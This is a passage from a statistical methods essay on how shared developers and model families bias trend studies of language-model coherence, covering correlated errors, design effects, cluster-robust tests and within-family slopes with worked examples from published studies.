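TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model from a separate academic team, scored 0.698, which is 0.41 more than Llama 3.2 1B. That gap is well over twice the difference between sizes in either pair, so who trained a model seems to matter more here than its size.

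### Evidence that models are related

Two good models agree on most right answers even if they are unrelated, so researchers look for relatedness by comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard from Stanford, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

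A regression then related this agreement to what the two models have in common. In a third set, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the regression's outcome is the correlation between two models' differences from human ratings. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Coefficient | Hugging Face, 349 models | Helm, 71 models | Résumés, 20 models |
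|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Same architecture | 0.076 | not included | not included |
| Accuracy of one model | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| Accuracy of the other | 0.013 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| Product of the two accuracies | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.043 |

All of these coefficients have p < 0.001 except the one for sharing a company in the résumé set, which has a standard error of 0.012. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture raises the predicted agreement of two average models from 40% to 54%. On Helm, sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points, but two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 74% of the time. Choosing one model per company therefore does not make a sample independent, especially among the most accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer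 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

When developers do not disclose how they made a model, its outputs can suggest which others it resembles. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapt a method from population genetics, in which a prompt plays the part of a gene and a model's continuation plays the part of an allele, one of the variants of that gene. They took lines from mathematics and programming test sets, cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters and had every model continue it 32 times. Because models divide text into tokens differently, they compared only the first four characters of each continuation. They settled on 128 prompts as a good balance between precision and cost. The similarity of two models is

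S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √[Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²]

where P₁(a|g) is how often the first model gives continuation a to prompt g, and each sum covers all prompts and continuations. Suppose that on one prompt the first model writes "the " 75% of the time and "a sq" 25% of the time, while the second splits evenly between them. Then S is 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, here 0.11, and it is zero for two models with identical habits.

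The neighbour joining algorithm turns the distances into a family tree. It finds two models that are close to each other relative to their distance from the rest, replaces them with an inferred common ancestor, and repeats until one tree connects all the models. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the tree largely recovered the known families, and it matched the documented lineage of five models descended from Mistral's. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree of 305 models from a different measure of behaviour and also found members of the same family close together.

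These trees show resemblance, which may come from shared training text rather than descent. They can still help an analyst find undeclared relatives before deciding what counts as a family. When biologists compare species, for instance to relate brain size to body size, they also use the tree to weight the data, because two species of ape are not two independent cases. A coherence study could do the same, but it would first have to check that models with similar outputs also have similar coherence scores.

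Open models often come with a record of the parent models they were built from. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 2.6 million models on Hugging Face and found usable information about descent for 750,495. After cleaning, their map contained 685,139 models, of which only 61,386 (9%) had no recorded parent. Most of the others were fine-tuned versions, small add-ons or compressed copies. The largest connected group held 43.7% of the map. A study that drew models at random from the site would therefore collect mainly related models. Trend studies are less affected because they mostly use developers' own releases.

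The records also omit shared training text and imitation across companies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try to detect such hidden similarity with a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. Two answers that compress much better together than apart have patterns in common. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts this way, adjusting for the answers' length and mix of characters. The more two models differed on this measure, the less often they shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which is modest, but the correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks.

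Within each benchmark, Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 703 pairs. The pairs overlap because each model appears in 37 of them, so Tieman and Markou calculated the benchmark's interval by resampling models instead of pairs. Kim and colleagues' largest set has more than 60,000 pairs and standard errors of 0.003 or less, which would be too small if the regression treated the pairs as independent.

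Unrelated models also fail together when a question is hard. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) account for this by estimating, for each pair of models, each question's difficulty from the failures of all the other models. They then compare how often the pair fails together with the rate expected if the two models failed independently at that difficulty. They still find significant dependence among 18 models from six families.

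### From related models to an effective sample size

A trend study requires an estimate of how similar coherence scores are among models in the same family. Shared exam mistakes do not measure this directly, because two models could miss the same questions and still have quite different cycle rates. The intraclass correlation of the coherence scores, written ρ, is the share of their variation that is between families rather than within them. A simple formula uses ρ to give the precision of an average.

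Suppose a study has N models in families of m, and the scores have variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of the variance of each model plus the covariances between relatives. Each model contributes σ² and has m − 1 relatives, each of which adds ρσ². The sum therefore has variance Nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], and dividing by N² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. For 24 models in six families of four, with an intraclass correlation of 0.6, it is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The effective sample size is then 24/2.8, or about 8.6, which means the average is as precise as one from about 8.6 unrelated models. The effective sample size would be 24 if models in the same family were no more alike than models from different families, and 6 if all models in a family had the same score.

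Adding sizes to the same families barely helps. Using eight sizes in each of the six families would double the number of models to 48 but raise the effective sample size only from 8.6 to 9.2, and no number of sizes could raise it above 6/0.6 = 10. Twelve families with four sizes each would also give 48 models, but the effective sample size would be about 17.

The intraclass correlation is hard to estimate from so few families. If 24 models in six families gave an estimate of 0.6, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the effective sample size could be from about 6 to 15. A study should therefore report results for several plausible values of the correlation.

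Researchers have applied the same formula to panels of models that grade text or other models' work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. With all nine treated as one group, the panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, which makes 21 judge configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the exact loss of precision for an average of raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

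If all nine of Kohli's models are equally more coherent because they learned from the same web pages, the whole trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. This kind of similarity therefore doesn't mean that a trend across the nine would rest on only about two models. Influences that only some of the models share can change the slope. These may be strongest among the most capable models, since Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models make the most similar mistakes. If the leading developers all train on the same kind of data and it improves consistency, the line will tilt even if capability has no effect.

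### The correction for a slope

Because a slope depends on where the models lie along the axis, its correction needs two intraclass correlations. One, ρx, describes the capability axis. The other, ρy, describes the residuals, the vertical distances between the models and the fitted line. Relatedness multiplies the variance of the slope by the Moulton factor, named after the economist Brent Moulton:

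Moulton factor = 1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a more general version that replaces the product ρx × ρy with a single correlation. This correlation measures how similar related models are in their position on the axis multiplied by their residual.

The table applies the formula to the same 24 models in six families of four, with ρy = 0.6.

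| How the families lie along the axis | ρx | Moulton factor | Equivalent unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family at a single level of capability | 1 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Families partly separated | 0.5 | 1.9 | 12.6 |
| Every family with the same ladder of sizes | −1/3 | 0.4 | 60 |

With partly separated families, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9 and the standard error by about 1.4. In the last row, where every family comes in the same four sizes, related models provide more information than unrelated ones. A vendor effect raises or lowers all four of a family's points together, so it cancels out of the slope. The usual formula counts that effect as random scatter, so ignoring families overstates the uncertainty.

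The formula assumes that families share one slope and that vendor effects are unrelated to capability. If slopes differ between families, six families provide only six slopes, however many models each contains. If the vendors with the most capable models also train for consistency, the pooled slope is biased, and adjusting its standard error does not remove the bias.

*AI Revealed Preferences* lists the developer and capability index of each of its 20 models, so a reader can calculate the Moulton factor. Because the groups differ in size, (m − 1) × ρx has to be replaced by a value calculated from the individual models. This value is twice the sum, over every pair of models in the same group, of the product of their differences from the average capability, divided by the sum of all the squared differences. Grouping by developer gives 0.07. With ρy = 0.6, the Moulton factor is 1.04, which increases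 the standard error by 2%. The factor is small because the developers with several models mostly cover a wide range of capability. For example, OpenAI's scores run from 24 to 57 and Google's from 21 to 57.

The correction depends heavily on which models an analyst regards as related, and other groupings of the same models change it more. Nine models ran without reasoning and have an average index of 26, nine always reason and average 40, and two switch reasoning on or off automatically and average 52. If the reasoning setting shifted the cycle rate enough to give the same ρy of 0.6, the factor would be 1.76.

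The number of independent models can greatly affect how precisely a correlation is estimated. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, report a correlation of −0.676 between MMLU accuracy and departures from expected utility in implicit lotteries. The 95% interval for its magnitude is 0.37 to 0.85 with 23 independent models and 0.43 to 0.83 with all 33 in the paper's appendix. With nine, it would be 0.02 to 0.92, which barely excludes zero.

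Nine is only an illustration, roughly the number of families in the appendix if the three OpenAI models count as one family. It would be the right number of independent models only if models in the same family had the same capability and the same residual. But the families cover wide ranges, and Qwen2.5 alone runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the horizontal axis were the logarithm of size, the 28 open models would have a Moulton factor of about 0.67 for ρy = 0.6, so the usual interval would be too wide. The factor is probably higher on the MMLU axis that Mazeika and colleagues used, because newer generations score better at every size. For a constant vendor effect, the interval for 23 models is probably closer to the truth than the one for nine.

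### Tests when there are few families

Economists usually handle related observations with cluster-robust standard errors, which do not require an estimate of the intraclass correlation. Here each family is a cluster. The method multiplies each model's difference from the average capability by its residual, then adds up the products within each family. It estimates the variance of the slope from the squares of these family totals. This allows for any pattern of similarity within families, as long as different families are independent.

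The method needs many families to work well. With five, the variance estimate rests on only five squared totals, so it is very noisy. It also tends to be too small, because influential families pull the fitted line towards themselves, which makes their residuals smaller than their true errors. The pull is especially strong from a family that supplies most of the largest models. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that such tests can give significant results far more often than they should. Raising the cut-off from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 2.78, the value for five families, helps but does not fully correct the problem when families differ greatly in size or position.

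One improvement is to refit the line without each family in turn and base the standard error on how much the slope changes. MacKinnon and colleagues report that this version, known as the cluster jackknife, typically performs better in simulations. The separate fits also show how much the trend depends on any one family. *AI Revealed Preferences* used them to check a different trend, the tendency of more capable models to avoid tedious work, and found the weakest correlation, 0.49, when it left out Google's Gemini models.

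For most studies, MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial data in which the true slope is zero. The analyst draws a flat line at the average coherence score and records how far each model falls above or below it. A coin toss for each family then decides whether all of its distances keep their signs or all switch, which preserves the similarity between models in the same family. The analyst fits a line to the new data, divides its slope by the cluster-robust standard error, and repeats the procedure with new coin tosses. The p-value is the share of these ratios that are at least as far from zero as the ratio from the real data.

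Five families allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of coin tosses. One pattern reproduces the original data and another produces its mirror image, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. With six families, the minimum is 0.031. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) finds matching limits for a related kind of regression, where the test can detect effects at the 10% level with five informative clusters and at 5% with six. Some analysts multiply the distances by one of six values instead of +1 or −1, which removes the minimum but adds no information about further families.

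In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the coherence scores among the model sizes within each family, recalculates the slope, and counts how often a shuffled slope is at least as steep as the real one. This works because, if size has no effect, every ordering of a family's scores is equally likely. Five families of three sizes have 6⁵ = 7,776 arrangements, so the test can produce very small p-values, but its result applies only to those five families. Shuffling scores across families would be a mistake because it would break up the similarity between models in the same family, which the test needs to preserve.

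A claim about families in general needs a test that treats each family as one observation. The sign test counts how many families have a rising slope. If rising and falling are equally likely, five families all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so five families cannot reach p < 0.05 even if they all agree. Six families can reach it if they all agree. With one exception, p is 0.070 for eight families and 0.039 for nine.

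The sign test ignores how steep the slopes are. Suppose the cycle rate in five families falls by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. A t-test on these five numbers gives a p-value of about 0.0001, because they are similar to each other and far from zero. The t-test's stronger result depends on the assumption that slopes across families roughly follow a bell curve, and five slopes are too few to check that assumption.

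## Trends within model families and differences between them

Coherence can rise strongly across a set of models while it falls inside every family. Suppose that three companies each sell three models with these scores:

| Family | Benchmark scores | Coherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 35, 40 | 62, 61, 60 |
| B | 50, 55, 60 | 72, 71, 70 |
| C | 70, 75, 80 | 82, 81, 80 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between benchmark score and coherence is 0.94, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.46 points of coherence per benchmark point. The usual formula gives a p-value below 0.001. But within each family, coherence falls by 0.2 points per benchmark point, so a company's strongest model is slightly less coherent than its weakest.

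This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises because the families differ in something besides capability. Family C might be the newest and have cleaner training text, or its developer might reward consistent answers in post-training. Either would raise all three of its coherence scores. If Family C also has the highest benchmark scores, the pooled line rises even though capability has no effect on coherence.

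Both slopes are correct, but the pooled one describes the market and the other describes what happens inside a family.

Linguists have the same problem, because languages also come in families. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The correlation is 0.58 between language families, but −0.07 between individual languages once the statistical model accounts for family. Within a family, then, languages with more speakers do not tend to have more sounds.

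Pooling can also hide a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) used statistics of a language model's internal activity to predict how much the model would gain from extra computation on texts in African languages. One statistic had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the gain, which fell to 0.061 after controlling for language. The same control moved another statistic's correlation from −0.009 to −0.127. An analyst who picked predictors by their pooled correlations would have kept the first statistic, even though the second had the stronger correlation once language was controlled for.

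### Splitting the capability axis

To find out how much of a pooled trend comes from inside families, an analyst can split each model's position on the capability axis into its family's average and its own distance from that average. This is the within-between decomposition, and it gives each part its own slope:

coherence = α + β_between × (family average) + β_within × (distance from family average) + family effect + error

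In the invented example, the families' average benchmark scores are 35, 55 and 75, and their average coherence scores are 61, 71 and 81. The slope between families is therefore +0.5, and the slope within them is −0.2. The pooled slope is always a weighted average of the two:

pooled slope = w × β_within + (1 − w) × β_between

Here w is the share of the variation along the capability axis that lies inside families. In the example, w is 6%, because each family covers 10 benchmark points while the nine models cover 50. The pooled slope is therefore almost entirely a comparison between companies. An analyst can calculate w from the list of models alone, before measuring coherence.

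### Pooled, fixed-effects and random-slope models

Most trend studies use one of three regressions. Let y_ij be the coherence score of model i in family j, x_ij its position on the capability axis, and e_ij its distance from the regression line.

| Regression | Equation | What the slope estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | y_ij = α + βx_ij + e_ij | The association across all models |
| Fixed effects | y_ij = α_j + βx_ij + e_ij | The average association inside the families studied |
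| Random slopes | y_ij = (α + a_j) + (β + b_j)x_ij + e_ij | The average association inside families of this kind, and how much it varies |

The fixed-effects regression gives each family its own intercept, α_j. This is equivalent to subtracting the family's average from both scores and fitting one line to the differences, so each model is compared only with others in its family. Anything that shifts all models in a family equally has no effect on the slope, even if the analyst hasn't thought of it. In the invented example, the slope is −0.2.

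With fixed effects, a family with a single model contributes nothing to the slope, and the regression can't estimate the effect of anything constant within a family, such as its vendor. Noise in the capability axis also weakens the slope more, because models in the same family differ less in capability than models in general. If the benchmark scores in the example had a random error of 3 points, the within-family slope would shrink to about 74% of its true value, and the pooled slope to 97%. A weaker trend within families than across them may therefore be partly due to this noise, which cannot reverse the trend's sign.

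Fixed effects for each generation can also remove too much. When a developer trains its next generation on seven times as much text, scale increases if the capability axis is training compute. The fixed effects discard this increase along with every other change the developer made, so the comparison is cleaner but omits part of what many people mean by scale.

The random-slope regression lets the slope differ between families. It treats the deviations a_j and b_j as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve. It pulls the slopes of families with few models or a narrow capability range towards the average, which is called shrinkage. The regression also assumes that a family's deviation is unrelated to its position on the capability axis, but this assumption fails in the invented example. Adding the family average as a separate variable, as in the decomposition,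 deals with this problem.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues (July 2025) published enough figures for readers to try the decomposition on real models. They tested base models from five families and read the probabilities directly instead of prompting the models for opinions. One of their ten categories is novelists. The prior is the probability that a model continues "My favourite author is" with a particular name, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The posterior is the same probability after the text "I prefer reading social observers". The likelihood is the probability of the words "social observers" when the author's name comes first.

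Bayes' theorem links the three. For two classes c₁ and c₂ (here the two authors) and evidence x, the study calculates

expected update = log[P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. Suppose a model assigns "social observers" three times as much probability after Austen as after Shakespeare. The expected update is log 3, or 1.10. If seeing that phrase raises the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69, which is in the right direction but too small. Each model's BCC covers 6,460 such comparisons, built from authors, evidence and opening remarks that GPT-4o generated.

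The BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count (p < 10⁻⁶). For a correlation of that strength, such a small p-value requires at least 17 models. The BCC rose with size in every family, except between GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. It also correlated significantly with four of six benchmarks, but not with IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, or MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning.

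The developers of Pythia saved copies of their models throughout training, so Imran and colleagues could track the BCC of four models during training. The score tended to rise, but not significantly. This comparison changes only the amount of training and keeps the company, the architecture and the source of the text constant. The evidence that size improves the BCC is therefore stronger than the evidence that more training does, although four models from one family are too few to rule out an effect of training.

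### The trend within its five families

The study's main table lists two sizes from each family. The last column below shows each family's estimated BCC at one billion parameters, based on the fixed-effects regression.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Slope per tenfold increase | Fitted BCC at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.594 (1.67 billion) | 0.688 (10.31 billion) | 0.119 | 0.576 |
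| Llama 3 | 0.658 (1.24 billion) | 0.739 (8.03 billion) | 0.100 | 0.646 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.667 (3.09 billion) | 0.743 (14.77 billion) | 0.112 | 0.618 |
| GPT-2 | 0.477 (0.14 billion) | 0.595 (1.61 billion) | 0.111 | 0.570 |
| Pythia | 0.505 (0.21 billion) | 0.681 (12.00 billion) | 0.100 | 0.572 |

The pooled correlation for these ten models is 0.94, the same as in the invented example, but the decomposition is very different. Per tenfold increase in parameters, the BCC rises by 0.120 in the pooled regression, 0.147 between families and 0.105 within them. About 65% of the variation in log parameter count is within families, compared with 6% in the example. The 95% interval for the between-family slope is wide, about 0.03 to 0.26, and includes the within-family slope.

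The five family slopes are similar, with an average of 0.108 and a 95% interval of about 0.098 to 0.119. This average counts every family equally, whereas the fixed-effects slope of 0.105 gives more weight to families that cover a wider range of sizes. Pythia gets 52% of the total weight because its larger model has 57 times as many parameters as its smaller one. Pythia also comes closest to measuring the causal estimand, because its developers trained every size on the same text. Its slope is 0.100.

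Differences between vendors therefore cannot explain this trend, though the families still differ considerably. At one billion parameters, the fitted score for Llama 3 is 0.076 higher than for GPT-2, which is as much as a fivefold increase in size would add. Newer training methods may not explain such differences, since Falcon 3 came out more than five years after GPT-2 and scores almost the same at equal size.

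The result depends more on the choice of score than on the choice of models. The BCC is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the updates, and a model that always moved half as far as Bayes' theorem requires would have a perfect score. The same table reports the update gradient, which is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones and should be 1. It lies between 0.295 and 0.482 for all ten models, so they all update much too little. The gradient is worse for the larger GPT-2 model (0.329) than for the smaller one (0.351). Across the five families, it rises by an average of 0.062 per tenfold increase in model size, with a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.14, which includes zero. Larger models get the pattern of updates right more reliably, but the evidence that they also get the size right is much weaker.

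Imran and colleagues argue that a correlation is a better measure than the average squared difference between the two updates. If a model assigned the same probability to every word, both updates would always be zero, and it would get a perfect score on the squared difference. They suspect that an earlier study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because it used a similar measure.

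The table lists only two sizes per family, so it cannot show whether the rise is steady. It also omits GPT-2 Large, which leaves out the study's one exception. The two Llama models, 3.2 1B and 3.1 8B, come from different releases.

All the models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none has had post-training, which could change both how coherent models are and how coherence changes with size. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a different test of probabilistic coherence. Both kinds came fairly close to obeying the rules of probability, but the base models deviated slightly more and differed more from one another. If post-training brings all models closer to coherence, larger models have less room to improve on smaller ones.

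### When families have different slopes

Few other measures of consistency behave as uniformly as the BCC. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured how much a model's performance changes when the same task is worded differently. Large models generally varied less than small ones. On the study's measure of variation across all templates, the larger model's advantage was greatest in the Llama family, but in the Qwen family the larger model varied more.

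*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asked three sizes of Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5 for a belief and a decision, then checked whether the decision followed from the belief. Before any extra training, between a quarter and a half of each model's direct decisions contradicted its stated belief, and this share barely fell with size. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the range of sizes is similar to the BCC study's, but the trend is much flatter.

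The slopes also seem to differ in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of models that grade text or code. It measures how far a model's verdict on one item shifts when the same conversation already contains many other verdicts. A consistent judge's verdict would not shift. The table gives this shift in standard deviations.

| Developer | Models, from smallest to largest | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.17 |
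| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.2 | 0.34, 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18, 0.27 |

Gemini appears to reverse the trend, but Flash ran with reasoning off and Pro's reasoning cannot be turned off entirely, so the two differ in more than size. Daily usage limits also left both models with far fewer answers than the others. The OpenAI pair comes from two generations, so its improvement could be due to newer training as easily as to size. Temkit considers the change across the Anthropic models too small to distinguish from noise and warns against drawing conclusions about providers from one to four models each.

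If slopes really differ between models, a single average can mislead. *DEPART* (2026) studied seven models in 54 languages to test whether models do worse in languages that their tokenizers split into many pieces. The pooled slope was near zero because some models had positive slopes and others had negative ones. The study therefore gave each model a random slope rather than a separate fixed slope, because it found fixed slopes less stable with so few models.

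A regression's terms for model families also have to match the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* examined whether the gap between accuracy in English and in other languages narrows as models grow. Its regression related correct answers to the logarithm of model size, the question's language and their interaction. The estimated interaction corresponded to a narrower gap in larger models, but its credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) included zero.

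A simple comparison within families gives a clearer answer. The study has results for more than one model size in five open families. On questions whose answers don't depend on the region, the gap narrows with size in Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, and stays at 9.2 percentage points in Apertus. Across the five families, the gap narrows by an average of 4.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 7.9.

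The regression's result may be less certain because it also includes models without a sibling, such as Mistral 7B, which has a gap of 17 points. An intercept for each family would absorb differences in overall accuracy but not in the gap. Unless each family also has its own term for the gap, the unusually wide gap of a small model such as Mistral 7B counts as evidence about the effect of size.

### Variance estimates from few families

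A random-slope regression estimates how much slopes vary between families, and this estimate is imprecise when there are few families. If slopes are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with three families, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) had this problem with training runs instead of model families. Three runs of the same procedure increased the share of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The standard deviation is 0.37, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 2.3. The study reports the range of the three results and makes no claim about how much a fourth run would differ.

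With few families, the estimated variance of the slopes between families is often exactly zero. The software compares the spread of the slopes with the spread that noise alone would produce, and reports zero if the observed spread is smaller. Suppose the true slopes vary as much as the noise in each slope. Even if the analyst knew the amount of noise, the estimate would be zero in about 26% of studies with five families and 4% of studies with twenty. When the estimate is zero, the confidence interval for the average slope is calculated as if all families had the same slope, so it is too narrow if their slopes differ. An estimate of zero is therefore poor evidence that families respond to scale in the same way.

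In the BCC data, the standard deviation of the five slopes is 0.008. With only two models per family, we cannot tell how much of this variation is a real difference between families and how much is noise, but this hardly affects the conclusion. The usual prediction interval for the slope of a sixth family of the same kind is about 0.083 to 0.133. Even if the true standard deviation were at the top of its interval, 0.024, nearly all families would have a clearly positive slope.

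With only a handful of model families, fitting a separate slope to each and running a t-test on the slopes is usually easier to defend than a complex regression. Readers can then see how many families there are and whether one is unusual. A Bayesian analysis can also keep the estimated variance between families away from zero, but with three or four families its result depends heavily on the prior.

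### How large vendor effects can be

The best measurements of vendor effects concern capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, on training compute, release period and developer:

log[score / (1 − score)] = β₀ + β log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

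Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and the developer accounted for 14%. Among the major developers' models, the developer's share was as high as 34%. At equal compute, Microsoft's models scored as if they had been trained with 60 times as much compute as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's as if they had been trained with 2.3 times as much. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds on the left of the equation, so a 60-fold increase would raise a score of 30% to about 64%.

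Even after controlling for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. Some of this gap is presumably due to differences between a company's model generations and product lines. A coherence study that includes several generations from one company should therefore give each generation its own intercept, because a single intercept for the company would let differences between generations affect the estimated slope. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that scaling laws for predicting benchmark scores are less accurate if they ignore differences between families.

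Models from the same company also behave somewhat alike. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for single words, such as the name of an unusual fruit, and compared their less common answers. Of the 93 models with a relative in the sample, 56 had answers most similar to those of a relative, compared with about 43 expected by chance.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, examined how models respond when a user pushes back against a position they have taken. Whether a model keeps its position depends mostly on its generation, and how it does so depends on its vendor. A study would therefore find a trend over time if it scored only whether models keep their positions, but a vendor effect if it scored how they do so. Separating the effects of generation and vendor requires a sample with several generations from each of several vendors.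 The BCC table cannot separate them because it has only one family per vendor.

A difference between vendors may also come from the wording of the test. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared emotional and plain objections to a model's answer. Plain objections unsettled the Qwen models more than emotional ones did, while the reverse was true for most of the Llama models. An earlier study by the same team used one sentence for each kind of objection and found its largest effect in the one-billion-parameter Llama model. That effect disappeared with five sentences for each kind, but the difference between the families remained in the larger models.

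### A study with vendor fixed effects

In the January 2026 draft of *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) sample three models from each of four vendors: a large model and a smaller one from what was then the current generation, and an older model. For Anthropic, these are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2. The sample allows one comparison by size and another by generation, each with vendor fixed effects.

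The models answered 16 questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. In one preference question, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Including the initial money, both choices are between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option the first time and gamble the second, which violates expected utility theory. The belief questions test for errors such as the gambler's fallacy and the neglect of base rates.

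Each model answered each question 100 times. The coherence score is the share of answers that Bini and colleagues classify as rational. For the size contrast, the regression is

P(rational) = Φ(α + β × Large + vendor effect)

where Φ converts the sum into a probability and Large is 1 for the larger model and 0 for the smaller. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets.

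| Contrast | Preference questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model minus older model | −23.1 (11.6) | +40.9 (12.5) |
| Larger model minus smaller model | −33.1 (9.1) | +23.9 (9.0) |

The larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs but fewer about preferences, where many of their answers matched the typical human mistake. Bini and colleagues suggest that post-training on human feedback makes models imitate human preferences, while more data and computation help models find the correct answer where one exists. If they are right about preferences, the decline in rational answers comes from a training practice that accompanied scale, and a vendor could avoid it by training differently.

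Two further experiments, with six models from three vendors, fit this pattern. The larger models made better short-term forecasts of a random series, but the shape of a stock's price chart had more influence on how much they invested in it.

Vendor fixed effects hardly change the estimates. The size effect on preference questions is −33.1 points with them and −32.1 without. The sample is balanced, with one large and one small model from each vendor, so a vendor's general level of rationality cannot bias the comparison between sizes. The vendors differ greatly. Averaged over the six preference questions, the share of rational answers is 52% for GPT-4, 39% for Llama 3 70B, 6% for Claude 3 Opus and 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a less balanced sample, differences this large could easily create a false size trend or hide a real one.

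The labels for the contrasts are less reliable than the design. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, which the study treats as the smaller version of GPT-4. GPT-4o also scores higher on MMLU, 88.7 against 86.5, so the OpenAI comparison would reverse if the models were ordered by capability instead of size. The contrast between generations is supposed to hold size roughly constant, but by the unofficial estimates in the paper, the newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have five to ten times as many parameters as their predecessors. Only Meta's two models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, are the same size.

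### What its standard errors cover

Bini and colleagues treat each call to a model as a separate human participant. For preference questions, the size contrast therefore has 4,800 observations, from eight models answering six questions 100 times each. The repetitions add little information, because the models mostly give the same answer every time. For the four large models, the share of rational answers is exactly 0% or 100% in 53 of the 64 combinations of model and question.

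Bini and colleagues cluster the standard errors for the 4,800 answers by question. This avoids the false precision that would come from treating repeated answers as independent, but it leaves only six clusters for preferences and ten for beliefs. With six clusters, the critical value is 2.57 standard errors. The generation effect on preference questions is only 1.99 standard errors from zero, so its p-value rises from just under 0.05 to about 0.10. The other three estimates in the table still pass this stricter test.

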